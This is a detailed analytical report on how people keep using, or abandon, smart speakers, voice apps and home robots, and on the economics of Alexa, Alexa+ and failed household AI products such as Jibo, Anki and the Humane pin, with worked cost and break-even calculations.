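Matter, a technical standard first released in 2022, lets smart home devices from different brands work together, mainly so that owners can use one app instead of one for each brand. It has grown slowly. The first version left out large appliances, which its developers planned to add in autumn 2023, according to Consumer Reports. Cameras took longer. Samsung announced in December 2025 that SmartThings was the first system to support Matter cameras. Another group of manufacturers, the Home Connectivity Alliance, published a specification in January 2023 to let an owner control, for example, an LG refrigerator and a GE oven from Samsung's app.

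YouGov's *In Britain's smart homes, a few devices dominate the market* reported that industry experts still thought Matter had yet to fully deliver the seamless experience promised to consumers. YouGov's own data showed that most British smart homes contained a mix of popular devices with little connection between them. A shared standard like Matter can save a family from needing a second or third app and make it easier to mix brands, but it can't make a message from the washing machine useful to someone who can already hear the beep. Because of Matter, a forecaster might reasonably raise the estimated share of buyers who connect an appliance, but has little reason to raise the estimated share who use a feature that a single brand's app already offered.

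## How use falls after purchase

An owner who has connected a product and learned its commands may still use it less each month, or stop. Sales figures don't show this, because they include speakers left in drawers as well as those used every morning. Use tends to follow one of three curves. The first is total abandonment, where owners keep giving up the product until almost none use it. The second is a plateau, where use drops in the early weeks and then levels off, usually at a few simple tasks. The third is growth, where owners use the product more over time, often because they have bought lights or locks that work with it.

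### Amazon's figures for Alexa

The best-known figures come from internal Amazon planning documents covering 2018 to 2021. *Alexa, Why Are You Still Here?* (Anand, 2021) reported that in some years 15% to 25% of people new to Alexa did not use it in their second week. *Alexa, have you peaked?* (Trusted Reviews) reported that 56% of Echo Dot owners used their speaker at least once a week, compared with 66% of standard Echo owners and 74% of people with an Alexa device that has a screen.

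Owners of models with a screen may use Alexa more for reasons other than the screen. The Dot is the cheapest model, so more of its owners probably received it as a gift or bought it on impulse. Someone who pays extra for a screen is more likely to have a use for it in mind.

Amazon disputed many of the figures as outdated or inaccurate. Voicebot's *Alexa Faces Uphill Battle to Hold User Interest* reports Amazon's response that the "vast majority" of people who register a device are still using it after a month or longer, and that tens of millions of people use Alexa every day. These statements are compatible with the documents, because if 15% to 25% of new users are inactive in the second week, the 75% to 85% who are active are a large majority. Amazon's statement also covers only people who registered a device, and people are more likely to be active at some point in a month than in a particular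 week.

The documents also suggest that owners settle on a few uses very early. Most used voice only to play music, set timers and turn on lights, according to Tech Monitor. According to a 2019 memo, new users found half the features they would ever use within three hours. Amazon told Voicebot that this figure dated from 2016 and was no longer accurate, and that people also often used Alexa for calls and messages, shopping and video. A year later, however, people familiar with the business told the Wall Street Journal that many customers used Alexa for only a few functions (Fortune, 2022). All this evidence comes from inside one company, so the reports don't confirm each other as independent studies would.

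Amazon's analysts concluded in 2020 that the smart speaker market had "passed its growth phase" and would expand by only 1.2% a year. Edison Research's surveys support this conclusion, showing that ownership barely changed between 2021 and 2025. When few new households are buying speakers, the number of weekly users depends mainly on how often existing owners use theirs.

### From owners to weekly users

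The same documents make it possible to convert ownership into weekly use. About 25% of US households had at least one Alexa device, according to Thurrott's *Amazon Alexa Has an Engagement Problem*. If every one of those households used it as Dot owners did, then

share of households using Alexa weekly = 0.25 × 0.56 = 0.14, or 14%.

If they all used it as owners of devices with screens did, the share would be

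0.25 × 0.74 = 0.185, or 18.5%.

The actual mix of devices should give a figure between the two. A forecaster who counted every owner as a weekly user would have overestimated the number of weekly users by a third to four fifths.

The 25% figure is plausible. In June 2019, a quarter of American adults told Pew Research Center that they had a smart speaker at home. That quarter included owners of Google's speakers, so Alexa's share must have been smaller then, but it had two years to grow before Anand's report.

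The weekly rates are less certain because the calculation applies them to American homes. Voicebot's data suggested that British and German owners used their speakers far more than Americans did, so if Amazon's rates cover several countries, the American rates may be lower.

It also assumes that each household has one device. If a home had two Dots and used them independently, the chance that someone used at least one in a given week would be 1 − 0.44², or 81%, which would make about 20% of all households weekly users. That is too high, because a family that ignores the Dot in the kitchen will probably ignore the one in the bedroom. A range of 14% to 20% allows for homes with two devices, but not for Amazon's objection that some of the figures are wrong.

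Of the roughly 130 million households in the United States, 14% to 18.5% is between 18 and 24 million. That fits Amazon's "tens of millions" of daily users, though Amazon was counting individual customers worldwide. The documents do not show how many of these households used Alexa for the tasks in its demonstrations.

### The second week of a voice app

Retention was far worse for voice apps, such as Alexa's skills. In January 2017, the analytics company VoiceLabs found that someone who tried a voice app had only a 3% chance of using it in the second week, according to Fortune's *Amazon Echo and Google Home Face Hurdles in Voice App Retention*. A few apps kept more than 20% of their users. Alexa had 7,000 apps at the time, and only 31% of them had more than one customer review.

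Voicebot's *Voice App Retention Doubled In 9 Months According to VoiceLabs Data* (2017) reported that voice app retention had risen above 6% by September 2017. Adam Marchick of VoiceLabs attributed the rise to people becoming more comfortable talking to assistants and developers doing more marketing. VoiceLabs sold analytics to those developers, so it had an interest in reporting an improvement. Even after doubling, the rate was only about half of what VoiceLabs gave for phone apps.

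| What people had started using | Active in the second week |
|---|---|
| A voice app, January 2017 | 3% |
| A voice app, September 2017 | Just over 6% |
| A phone app, by VoiceLabs' comparison | 11% to 13% |
| Alexa as a whole, in some years | 75% to 85% |

The first and last rows describe many of the same people. Someone who tries a trivia game once and goes back to playing music has stopped using the game but is still active on Alexa. Fortune mentions music, audiobooks and lights as the things people returned to. People therefore abandoned nearly all voice apps but kept using the device.

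Some journalists took the 3% retention figure for apps as a sign that smart speakers were a fad. Sales then accelerated, with 4.2 million speakers sold worldwide in the second quarter of 2017. Low app retention rightly suggested that people would use their speakers for only a few tasks, but it was a poor predictor of how many people would buy one.

Marchick also described two apps, each with more than 10,000 monthly users, that show how promotion can hide a loss of users. One app's monthly users grew by 22% in June and 58% in July, and its weekly users settled at a higher level than before. The other ran a promotion in June that increased its monthly users 26-fold. A second promotion in July raised them another 87%, yet weekly users fell slightly. The app was attracting people who tried it once and left but still counted as monthly users.

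### What the logs show

Amazon's percentages measure how many owners are active, while logs from individual homes measure how much each household uses the device over time. Bentley and colleagues analysed 65,499 commands from 88 homes with a Google Home speaker, over an average of 110 days. The study's main finding about change, according to *He Is Just Like Me* (Garg and Sengupta, 2020), was that a household's use settled after the first few days. The median household gave 4.1 commands a day, according to *The Use of Smart Home Speakers by the Elderly* (Purao, Hao and Meng, 2021).

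Mozilla describes the same Google Home logs and gives a median of 10 commands on days when people used the speaker. Together, the two medians suggest that a typical speaker sat idle on more than half of all days. Purao and colleagues report that music made up 40% of requests and information 17%, while Mozilla ranks hands-free search first. The researchers evidently sorted the same commands differently, so a precise percentage for any one task is somewhat doubtful.

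Garg and Sengupta followed use for longer, collecting 38,465 commands from 18 families with children over an average of 58 weeks. Families gave their Google Home about 37 commands in each week they used it. On average, though, nobody in the family used it in 15 of the 58 weeks, about a quarter of the period. Most of these gaps were temporary, caused by holidays, visitors or a loss of interest.

In three families, the gap in use came soon after the first few weeks. One of these families did not use its speaker from week 5 to week 30, and kept it unplugged for much of that time, because they worried that it was always listening and were unsure what it was for. The mother later told the researchers, "But now, we are hooked to it." In a survey at week 20, this family would have been counted as having given up the speaker.

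The adults in these families kept trying new commands, but few of the experiments became habits, and 80% of adult use stayed within 13 of the 29 categories. Children's habits changed more. One teenage boy mostly played games on the speaker for the first year, then moved on to alarms, the weather, music and controlling other devices. The study can't show how often households stop using a speaker entirely, however, because Garg and Sengupta accepted only families with a child who actively used one.

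Purao and colleagues installed an Amazon Echo in the homes of eight people over 65 near Boston, rather than selecting people who were already users. One dropped out, and the researchers followed the other seven for 178 to 413 days. Use declined in six of the seven homes, usually after a peak in the first few months. One participant stopped for 92 days and then resumed. The least active participant used the speaker 254 times in 360 days, less than once a day. In the seventh home, the participant used it 1,887 times in 405 days, and use rose slightly over time.

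The researchers had set up the speakers and turned off shopping, so neither difficult installation nor disappointment with shopping can explain the decline. The counts overstate the number of requests because the log recorded "Alexa" as a separate entry whenever someone paused after saying it. These entries made up 29% of the total.

Differences between participants help explain why some studies found a decline in use and others did not. Purao and colleagues describe research by Sciuto and colleagues in which use stayed constant from week to week after some early experimentation. Its participants came from an online forum, had a median age of 32 and had owned their speakers for about a year. People who join a forum about their speaker are unlikely to have stopped using it. Beneteau and colleagues, by contrast, found that families used and explored an Echo Dot less over time, according to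 *Investigating the Day-to-Day Experiences of Users with Traumatic Brain Injury* (2023). The families often learned of new uses from friends and relatives, not from the Alexa app.

Evidence over several years is scarce. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022) concluded that use seems to stabilise after a playful phase, but found little data beyond days or months. *A Survey Investigating Usage of Virtual Personal Assistants* (2018) covered 118 people who had used an assistant, most of them on a phone. The share who used it several times a day was considerably higher among people who had reached six months of use, and slightly lower among those who had passed two years. The survey compared different people at one time, so the dip could reflect who bought assistants early rather than a change in anyone's habits.

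### Robots after the novelty

Households take longer to settle into a routine with home robots than with speakers. For *Robots in the Wild* (2009), Sung, Christensen and Grinter gave a Roomba to each of 30 households and interviewed them before it arrived, on delivery, and after two weeks, two months and six months. Use changed more between two weeks and two months than in the following four months, so the researchers recommend waiting at least two months before judging whether a household has adopted a robot.

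Roomba use changed differently from one household to another. After two weeks, one household ticked 10 of the 11 Roomba activities on the researchers' list, including watching it for fun. At six months it ticked none, not even cleaning. Another ignored its robot for four months and began using it regularly in the fifth, after taking it to a cottage. A third had planned to let the Roomba do most of the vacuuming but ended up using it to clean particular spots.

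These accounts probably overstate use. Participants got the robots for free, and some felt guilty about neglecting them. One household had run its Roomba only a couple of times in two months, and when the researchers asked why, its members talked about how often they should have used it. Reports of technical problems also rose between the second and the sixth month, so a plateau at six months may not last as the machines age.

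In the first two weeks, 18 of the 30 households demonstrated their Roomba to visitors or relatives. These people therefore tended to see the robot when its owners were most excited about it. This makes it harder to predict adoption from early enthusiasm, because word of mouth, which drives the steep part of the S-curve, often comes from people who do not yet know whether they will keep using the product.

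Researchers later put Roombas in nine other homes for six months. By the end, three households had made the robot part of their cleaning routine, four used it occasionally but would not have bought one, and two had stopped using it. Before seeing the robot, members of the households that later stopped had the highest expectations, averaging 5.7 on a seven-point scale, and members of those that adopted it had the lowest, averaging 4.5. Two homes are too few to prove anything, but the pattern is consistent with an impressive demonstration helping to sell a robot and then making it disappointing.

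In *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk (2017) report the largest home trial of social robots, which are meant to keep people company. They placed 70 robots in homes for six months and asked people why they refused or abandoned them. They concluded that a robot has to be enjoyable and easy to use for people to accept it at first, and useful for them to keep using it. A demonstration is much better at showing that a robot is enjoyable than at showing that it will still be useful months later.

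*Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, which also covers 70 robots over a period of up to six months, found that people's ratings fell at first and later rose. It attributes the rise to people coming to like what is familiar. Ratings could also have risen because people who gave up on the robot stopped answering the questionnaires. If five people rate a robot 6 out of 7 and five rate it 3, the average is 4.5. If three of the people who rated it 3 then drop out, the average rises to 5.1 although nobody has changed their mind.

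*Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) reports the same split between novelty and usefulness in a trial of a robot that helps families with school-related activities at home. Use generally fell as the novelty wore off, but the main activities held up better than extras such as jokes and dances. Many of the children expected to keep doing the main activities in the long term, but they had just spent time with the robot, and their predictions should count for less than their actual use.

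### Steady and rising use

Some people use a voice assistant heavily for a long time. *Interacting with Alexa* (Senette, 2026) followed an Italian adult with Down syndrome for nine months. Except in August 2025, when the device was off, use stayed between about 600 and 850 interactions a month, with no sign of decline. It was highest in September, the month after the break. At 20 to 28 interactions a day, this person used Alexa at least seven times as much as the older people in Purao and colleagues' study.

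Much of that use was for music and controlling the device, so even this person used Alexa mainly for a few purposes. Alexa was also more useful to this person than to most owners, because screens and menus can be difficult for people with Down syndrome. The logs included reminders that Alexa started itself, such as to take medicine, and a caregiver was involved. The case shows that use doesn't always fade, but we can't tell from one person how often it fades.

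Training may also help sustain use. *Studying Exploration & Long-Term Use of Voice Assistants by Older Adults* describes ten residents of a long-term care community who took a training programme that encouraged them to explore Alexa and were still using it after at least a year. They used it for company and mental stimulation as well as daily routines. The study included only people who had adopted Alexa, so it gives no retention rate. Few households will get such training with their speaker.

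Use grew most visibly in homes that bought more equipment. Most of the families in Garg and Sengupta's study wanted a speaker for music, and began controlling other devices by voice only as they acquired them. One father had bought a Google Home as a Bluetooth speaker. He later connected the television, lights, fan and security system to it, and said he could not imagine managing them without voice commands. Use of the speaker in such homes depends partly on sales of other products, so a forecast for the speaker has to include those sales.

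Amazon says that Alexa+, the version of Alexa built on a language model, has increased use. In August 2026 it announced that customers talked to Alexa+ on Fire TV, its television devices, nearly twice as much as to the original Alexa and chose its top recommendation over 40% more often. Rijo (2026) points out in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* that Amazon gave no time period, starting level or method for either figure.

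More talking does not necessarily mean more use. Alexa+ lets a viewer ask for a thriller and then add "something newer" or "with a female lead", so finding one film may now take three requests instead of one. The doubling could also come entirely from people who already talked to their televisions, a minority in Consumer Reports' 2025 survey. A 40% rise in how often people pick the top result could be a change from 10% to 14% or from 50% to 70%.

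Before the announcement, Fire TV owners without a Prime membership had to pay a monthly fee for Alexa+, which probably kept out people with little interest in it. On 19 August, Amazon began automatically upgrading all compatible devices in the United States, so the number of televisions with Alexa+ is no longer evidence of demand. A better measure would be the share of owners who talk to it every week six months after the upgrade, compared with the 56% to 74% in the old documents.

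### Telling the curves apart

Second-week figures cannot distinguish the three curves. Suppose 800 of 1,000 buyers are active in the second week. If a fifth of the remaining users stopped each week, 168 would be active in the ninth week and 4 in the twenty-sixth. In Amazon's weekly figures, 56% to 74% of Alexa owners were active, which is too many for this curve unless nearly all of the owners had just bought their devices. Most of the loss must have come early, with use levelling off afterwards, as it did for the Roombas.

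A weekly rate of 74% could mean that 74% of owners use the device every week and the rest have quit. It could also mean that nobody has quit but each owner skips about one week in four, much as the families in Garg and Sengupta's study did. In the first case, 74% of owners would use the device at least once in any four weeks. In the second, if the idle weeks fell at random, the share would be 1 − 0.26⁴, or more than 99%.

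The difference between occasional users and people who have thrown the device away matters to a company deciding whether to improve a product or find new customers, since occasional users are easier to win back. Owners include both groups, and their idle weeks come in clusters. To separate the groups, a forecaster needs records that follow the same owners for months rather than a single weekly percentage.

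When there are no records of long-term use, a forecaster can still look at the job the product does. Owners have a reason to keep using a product for music or a recurring chore such as vacuuming after the novelty has gone, but not for a joke or a dance. Demonstrations often feature the most surprising ability, which may be the one people use least by the third month. It is safer to base the forecast on the most ordinary recurring task and the number of owners who have it, and to treat any use data from the first two months as an upper limit. The forecast should include growth beyond that level only if there is a specific reason to expect it, such as compatible lights and locks that the household is likely to buy.

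## Who pays for household AI products

Setting a kitchen timer is the kind of everyday task that keeps a smart speaker in use for years, but it earns the speaker's maker nothing. The maker pays a little to process each request, and it pays for security updates and customer support as long as the device stays connected. A product can therefore be used weekly in millions of homes and still stall at the last stage, where income has to cover the cost of making and running it. The company may then raise the price, cut the staff who improve the product or close the service, any of which can reduce the number of households using it.

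### Amazon's plan to earn after the sale

Amazon sold the Echo cheaply, hoping to earn money later from its use. Kanebridge News' *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2024, reports that Amazon generally sold its speakers at or below the cost of making them and sometimes gave them away in promotions. Dave Limp, who ran the devices business, told the Journal in 2019 that "we make money when people actually use the device". Google also priced its speakers very low at the time, and Amazon's staff checked Google's prices constantly.

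Amazon expected Alexa to make money through shopping, subscriptions and advertising. Few people shopped by voice, services such as home security sold poorly, and advertisements annoyed owners so much that the company limited them. Customers mostly used Alexa for free tasks such as setting alarms and checking the weather. One former senior employee told the Wall Street Journal, "We worried we've hired 10,000 people and we've built a smart timer."

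### How little people bought by voice

In August 2018 the technology news site The Information reported, citing people who had seen Amazon's internal data, that owners had used only about 2% of Alexa speakers to make a purchase that year. Of the people who tried it, 90% did not try again. Amazon disputed the numbers but offered no others, according to Quartz's *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice*. About 50 million speakers had been sold, so there would have been about a million buyers, of whom perhaps 100,000 tried again.

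Some forecasts at the time put annual voice shopping sales at $40 billion within a few years, according to MediaPost's *Alexa Hardly Thriving As Commerce Channel*. That would be $800 a year for each of the 50 million speakers, or $40,000 a year for each buyer if only 2% of owners bought anything.

Surveys had suggested a much larger market. In September 2017, 57% of smart speaker owners told NPR and Edison Research that they had ordered something with the device, according to MarTech's *Amazon internal data suggest ‘voice-commerce’ virtually nonexistent*. Some respondents may have misremembered, but the two figures also measure different things. The survey counted anyone who had ever ordered something, while the internal figure covered purchases from Amazon in about seven months of 2018. Amazon told the Journal in 2024 that more than half of Echo owners had used it to shop, close to the survey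 figure, but would not say how often or how much they bought. Revenue depends mainly on repeat purchases. In a 2020 survey cited in Carpenter's *Alexa, why is your department shrinking?* (2022), 2% of respondents said they shopped by voice regularly and 63% had no interest in it.

Growth rates can obscure such a small base. *Amazon Says Alexa Voice Shopping Tripled During 2018 Holiday Season* (Reisinger, 2018) reported the company's claim only months after the 2% figure appeared, and both could easily be true.

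Shoppers like to see products and compare them before buying, according to *Amazon mulls $5 to $10 monthly price tag for unprofitable Alexa service* (Bensinger, 2024), so the obstacle to voice shopping was probably not speech recognition. This preference leaves reorders of familiar products, which earn little. Suppose Amazon keeps 5% of each sale as profit and an owner reorders $20 of detergent four times a year. Amazon makes $4 a year from the speaker, but only if the owner would otherwise have bought the detergent from another shop, rather than from Amazon on a phone.

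### The reported losses

Amazon has never published a profit or loss for Alexa. Amazon (2026) divides its third-quarter results into North America, International and its cloud computing business, so the devices' results are part of much larger totals. Outsiders know about Alexa's finances from internal documents and employees.

| Period | Reported loss | What the figure covers | Where it appeared |
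|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2021 | Over $25 billion | All Amazon devices, including Echo, Kindle, Fire TV and doorbells | Kanebridge News |
| 2018 | Over $5 billion | The same | Kanebridge News |
| 2019 | Over $6 billion | The same | Kanebridge News |
| First quarter of 2022 | $3 billion | Worldwide Digital, a unit that also includes Prime Video | Fox Business |
| All of 2022, as expected in November | About $10 billion | Alexa and other devices | Fox Business, 9to5Google |

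The last two rows come from a 2022 investigation by Business Insider. According to 9to5Google, its $10 billion estimate came from an employee familiar with the hardware team, who was projecting the combined loss for Alexa and other devices. The figure is often reported as Alexa's own loss, as in Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa on track to lose $10 billion this year*. It is twice the "more than $5 billion" a year that the Journal had reported for the same business a few days earlier. Because the Kindle and the Ring doorbell made money, the unprofitable products, notably the Echo, lost more than the totals suggest.

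Computing was probably a minor part of these losses. Alexa was handling about a billion interactions a week, according to 9to5Google, or 52 billion a year. At that volume, $10 billion comes to 19 cents per interaction, far more than it could have cost to answer a weather request with the technology of the time. Salaries are a likelier explanation. The devices business employed more than 15,000 people at its peak. If each cost Amazon $250,000 a year, which seems reasonable for a company hiring many engineers, the total was $3.75 billion, more than half the loss reported for 2019.

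The losses make it look very unlikely that Alexa brought in more than $10 billion in revenue by 2020, as RBC had forecast, but they don't rule it out, since a business can have large revenue and larger costs. Bensinger's sources said in 2024 that the service had never turned a profit.

### Downstream impact

Amazon's managers could approve these losses for years because an internal measure called "downstream impact" made the devices look better. It puts a dollar value on what customers spend elsewhere at Amazon after they get a product. A team of economists developed it in 2011, and it worked well for the Kindle. People who buy an e-reader then buy e-books, so the Kindle team could reasonably claim part of that revenue even though another department sells the books. The Ring doorbell hardly needs the measure because more than half of Ring's customers take out a security subscription.

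Crediting the Echo with its buyers' later spending worked badly. According to the Journal's sources, the devices team presented the top of the estimated range in its pitches to senior management, and different teams could count the same money. If a customer bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick and then joined Prime, Amazon's membership program, both teams could claim a share of the fee. It is harder to estimate what customers would have spent anyway. A household that buys a speaker from Amazon is probably a keen Amazon customer already, so the speaker may account for little of its later spending.

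Andy Jassy, who became Amazon's chief executive in 2021, often asked managers to show a path to profit without counting downstream impact. In October 2022 Amazon ended Glow, a year-old video-calling device that lost money on each sale and did not recover it from later use. The following month Carpenter reported that the devices division would bear the largest share of about 10,000 job cuts. Amazon made a second round of cuts in 2023.

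Amazon's spokeswoman told the Journal that it would continue to judge businesses partly by how they help the rest of the company. Jassy told analysts in the summer of 2026 that "everywhere Alexa goes, it drives momentum for the business", Retail Dive reported. That may be true, but forecasters outside Amazon can't test it, so they have no sound basis for counting it as revenue.

### Alexa+ and the price of a subscription

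A paid Alexa was the obvious remedy. In June 2024 Amazon was considering $5 to $10 a month for a version built on a language model, and some of the staff working on it told Bensinger that they struggled to see why customers would pay for something they already got free. Daniel (2024), in *Amazon’s money-bleeding Alexa division could face more cuts*, reports a calculation by analysts at Bank of America. They assumed that one in five of the half billion Alexa devices had an active user, and that one in ten of those users would pay $5 a month:

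500 million × 0.20 × 0.10 × $5 × 12 = $600 million a year.

A $10 monthly fee would bring in $1.2 billion a year. The analysts called these estimates conservative, but the revenue would have covered between an eighth and a quarter of the $5 billion lost each year, before the cost of the more expensive software.

Amazon charges $19.99 a month for unlimited use of Alexa+ without Prime and nothing extra for Prime members, according to AllMind's *Amazon Makes Alexa+ AI Assistant Available To Everyone In U.S*. Prime costs $139 a year, while a year of Alexa+ alone costs about $240. Anyone willing to pay for Alexa+ does better to join Prime and get the deliveries and films as well, so the monthly fee can't be bringing in much. It seems to serve mainly as a reason to join Prime or stay in it. Amazon followed the same plan in Japan in October 2026, where Alexa+ will cost ¥3,000 a month after a free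 trial period and nothing extra for Prime members (ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料*). ChatGPT also costs ¥3,000 a month there (石井 2026, *プライム会員には追加料金なしの生成AI｢Alexa+｣日本上陸､アマゾンはなぜChatGPTと同じ月額3000円のAIを家庭に持ち込むのか*).

Bundling Alexa+ with Prime can be profitable. If Alexa+ kept one Prime member in a hundred from cancelling each year, it would preserve about $1.39 in fees per member, less what Amazon spends on deliveries and films for the members who stay. Whether that covers the cost of running Alexa+ is unclear, because Amazon has not published a total. The leaked figures cover only parts of the service. Moonraker, an unreleased project to let Alexa carry out several linked tasks from one request, would need more than $100 million of computing on specialized chips in 2026, according to internal documents that Business Insider obtained (The Next Web's *Amazon’s secret ‘Moonraker’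 project pushes Alexa into the AI-agent race*). That is more than $1 a year per user based on Bank of America's figure of 100 million active users, or more than $10 if only 10 million people used Moonraker. One of the documents raised the possibility of delaying the project or scaling it back.

Other documents, from late 2025 and early 2026, show Amazon moving Alexa+ requests from Anthropic's Claude models to its own cheaper ones. Amazon also began storing answers for reuse and handling more requests with fixed responses, according to TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026). The News International's *AI's new metric* (2026) describes the replacement models as weaker than Anthropic's. This is another reason to discount demonstrations, since a company can pay to run the best available model for a handful of conversations and then run the public service on whatever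 model it can afford for millions of homes.

Amazon's evidence on revenue is thin. Jassy wrote to shareholders that people order three times as often with Alexa+ as they did before, according to The Next Web, but he gave no starting level. If the old rate was near the 2% of 2018, the new one is still low. In October 2026 Amazon announced that more than 400 million customers had used Alexa for Shopping, its shopping assistant, in a year, and that American users spent 50% more per order than other customers (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). The 400 million presumably includes many people typing questions on Amazon's website or app rather than talking to a speaker. The assistant may not have caused the larger orders, since people may be more likely to consult it when choosing a television than when reordering toothpaste. The remaining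 possible source of revenue is advertising, which Jassy has called "a lever to drive revenue" for Alexa+ (EMARKETER's *Amazon eyes ads and subscriptions to monetize Alexa+*), though it was one of the things owners disliked about the old Alexa.

### One sale, years of service

Amazon, which had operating income of $28.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, can absorb losses that would put a smaller company out of business. The makers of several other household devices had no such income to cover their losses. In an invented example, a company sells 100,000 robots a year and makes $100 on each, or $10 million. Each robot then costs $2 a month for servers, support and updates. In the first year, sales easily cover this cost. By the fifth year, if all the robots are still working, the company is supporting 500,000 of them at a cost of $12 million a year and still making $10 million from new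 sales. It needs sales to keep growing to pay for the robots it has already sold, and the longer owners keep using them, the more sales it needs.

| Product | Price | Units sold | Money behind it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jibo, a tabletop companion robot | $899 | Several thousand advance orders | About $73 million from investors | The company wound down in 2018 and the servers began closing in 2019 |
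| Anki's toy robots, Cozmo and Vector | $180 and $250 | About 1.5 million, by the company's count | About $200 million from investors | Closed in 2019 after a funding round collapsed |
| Amazon Astro, a wheeled home robot | $1,600 | Not published | Over $1 billion in development | Still on sale by invitation only in July 2024 |
| Humane AI Pin, a wearable assistant | $699, plus $24 a month | About 10,000 | About $230 million from investors | HP bought the assets for $116 million in February 2025 and the service closed |
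| iRobot's Roomba | From a few hundred dollars to over $1,000 | Over 40 million | A listed company from 2005 | Filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 |

These companies failed in different ways. Jibo reached customers late in 2017, when an Echo Dot cost about $50. It was more charming than the Dot but did fewer useful things. Investors had put in more than $10,000 for each robot ordered in advance. Anki had spent far less per robot, and its revenue approached $100 million in 2017. But it sold toys, which people buy once, mostly at Christmas, and it needed new money every few years to design the next one. Amazon never got far enough with Astro to test its running costs. It would have had to sell 625,000 of the robots at full price to recover the $1 billion it had spent on development, even if they had cost nothing to build.

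Humane charged $24 a month for its service. Ten thousand subscribers would have paid $2.9 million a year, enough for about a dozen engineers. Many buyers returned the device. Subscriptions can sustain a product only if enough people subscribe to cover staff as well as running costs.

iRobot is a different case because its product worked and households kept buying robot vacuums. Cheaper and often better machines from Chinese rivals took its customers. Amazon agreed in 2022 to buy the company for $1.7 billion, then dropped the deal in January 2024 when European regulators objected, by which time iRobot had borrowed $200 million to keep going. In December 2025 it agreed to pass into the hands of Picea, the Chinese manufacturer that built its robots and had bought up its debt. Robot vacuums had succeeded by any measure of adoption, and their best-known maker still went bankrupt. A forecast for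 a product is therefore not a forecast for the company that demonstrated it.

The more a product relies on its maker's servers, the more its owners lose if the company fails. A Roomba can clean a floor at the press of a button without a connection, and iRobot said its app would keep working through the bankruptcy. The Humane pin lost its calls, messages and AI answers on 28 February 2025, and customers who had owned one for more than 90 days got no refund. Jibo robots played their owners a farewell message. Another company later bought Anki's assets and offered Vector's owners a subscription to keep the robot's connected features. In a forecast, a server closure cuts use of every affected device to zero on the same day, and it may also make people warier of the next product that depends on a young company's servers.

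### Checking one device

A forecaster can test whether a product pays for itself with five quantities. Let P be what the company receives for the device, B what it costs to build and deliver, n the months it stays in service, r the average monthly revenue per device after the sale, and c the monthly cost of running it. Then

profit per device = P − B + n(r − c).

Staff who develop and maintain the product cost about the same whether the company sells a thousand devices or a million, so their cost per device sold is subtracted from the result.

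Consider an invented smart speaker with a language model. The company receives $50 for it and spends $55 to build and ship it. Owners keep it for 48 months and make four requests a day, about the median for the Google Home households described earlier. At half a cent a request, the model costs $0.60 a month, and support and updates cost another $0.40, so c is $1.00. One owner in ten pays $5 a month, which averages $0.50 per device, and extra shopping adds $0.10, so r is $0.60. Before staff costs,

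50 − 55 + 48 × (0.60 − 1.00) = −$24.20.

Employing 1,000 people at $250,000 each per year for the four years adds $1 billion. That is $10 per speaker if 100 million are sold, or $100 if 10 million are.

| Case | Sale | Four years of service | Staff | Result per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above, 100 million sold | −$5 | −$19 | −$10 | −$34 |
| Owners make twice as many requests | −$5 | −$48 | −$10 | −$63 |
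| Model cost falls to a thirteenth | −$5 | +$7 | −$10 | −$8 |
| One owner in five pays | −$5 | +$5 | −$10 | −$10 |
| Cheaper model, and one owner in five pays | −$5 | +$31 | −$10 | +$16 |
| As above, but only 10 million sold | −$5 | −$19 | −$100 | −$124 |

When a company charges a flat fee or nothing for an AI assistant, each extra request adds cost. Heavier use of a Kindle, by contrast, is good for Amazon because each book brings in money. Amazon CEO Andy Jassy has reported that people talk to Alexa+ twice as much as to the old Alexa, but this is good for Amazon only if some of the talking leads to purchases or keeps people in Prime.

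Because the inputs are rough, the most useful result is often the break-even point. In this example, with 100 million sold, r would have to reach about $1.31 a month to cover all costs. A forecaster can then ask whether households have ever paid that much for something similar. Even when a company keeps its inputs secret, it may still be clear whether it would make or lose money. If it sells the device at or below cost and a plausible r is below c, selling more devices won't make it profitable.

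### What cheaper models change

Chatbot companies have found customers who pay every month. The Information estimated in May 2026 that 34 AI start-ups were taking in nearly $80 billion a year, of which OpenAI and Anthropic had 89%. That includes businesses buying access to models, so the household share is smaller and hard to separate out. The figure is also revenue, not profit, and the companies spend heavily on training new models. Even so, a subscription covers its costs much more easily than a speaker does, because there is no device to build and P and B drop out of the formula. At half a cent a request, a $20 subscription covers 4,000 requests a month, more than 130 a day. If one user in twenty pays, the average is $1 per user, which covers 200 requests a month for each user, including those who pay nothing.

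Models are also getting cheaper quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In one example, the cost of answering a science question at a fixed level of accuracy fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. If a company kept its product the same, its model costs would soon be negligible, and the third row of the table would apply within a year.

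Companies rarely keep the product the same. Alexa+ replaced a cheap assistant with a costlier one, and Moonraker would have Alexa+ do several tasks where it now does one, with more computing for each. Amazon's leaked documents show that its managers were worried about the bill even while prices were falling fast. The 13-fold figure applies to the cost of a fixed ability, so a company's spending per household may fall slowly or even rise.

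Cheaper models would have prevented few of the failures described here. Alexa lost most of its money before language models arrived, on staff and cheap hardware, while its owners bought almost nothing through it. Jibo and Anki also predate language models. A modern model's quality, rather than its lower price, might have made Jibo better company and helped sell more robots, but Jibo would still have cost $899 and competed with the Echo Dot. Astro's $1 billion went on development, and iRobot lost to cheaper vacuum cleaners. Humane is the most likely exception, since faster and cheaper models would have improved a device that reviewers found slow, but it sold only 10,000 devices, too few to cover even its staff costs.

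Falling model costs could decide the outcome for Alexa+, because the speakers are already in people's homes and the main open question is whether Amazon can afford to give the service to every Prime member. Forecasters have good reason to expect free assistants to survive and improve on devices households already own. They can infer much less from falling model costs about a product that a company still has to build, ship and repair, and almost nothing about one that depends on paid human helpers, as 1X's NEO will at first.

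## Choosing products to compare with

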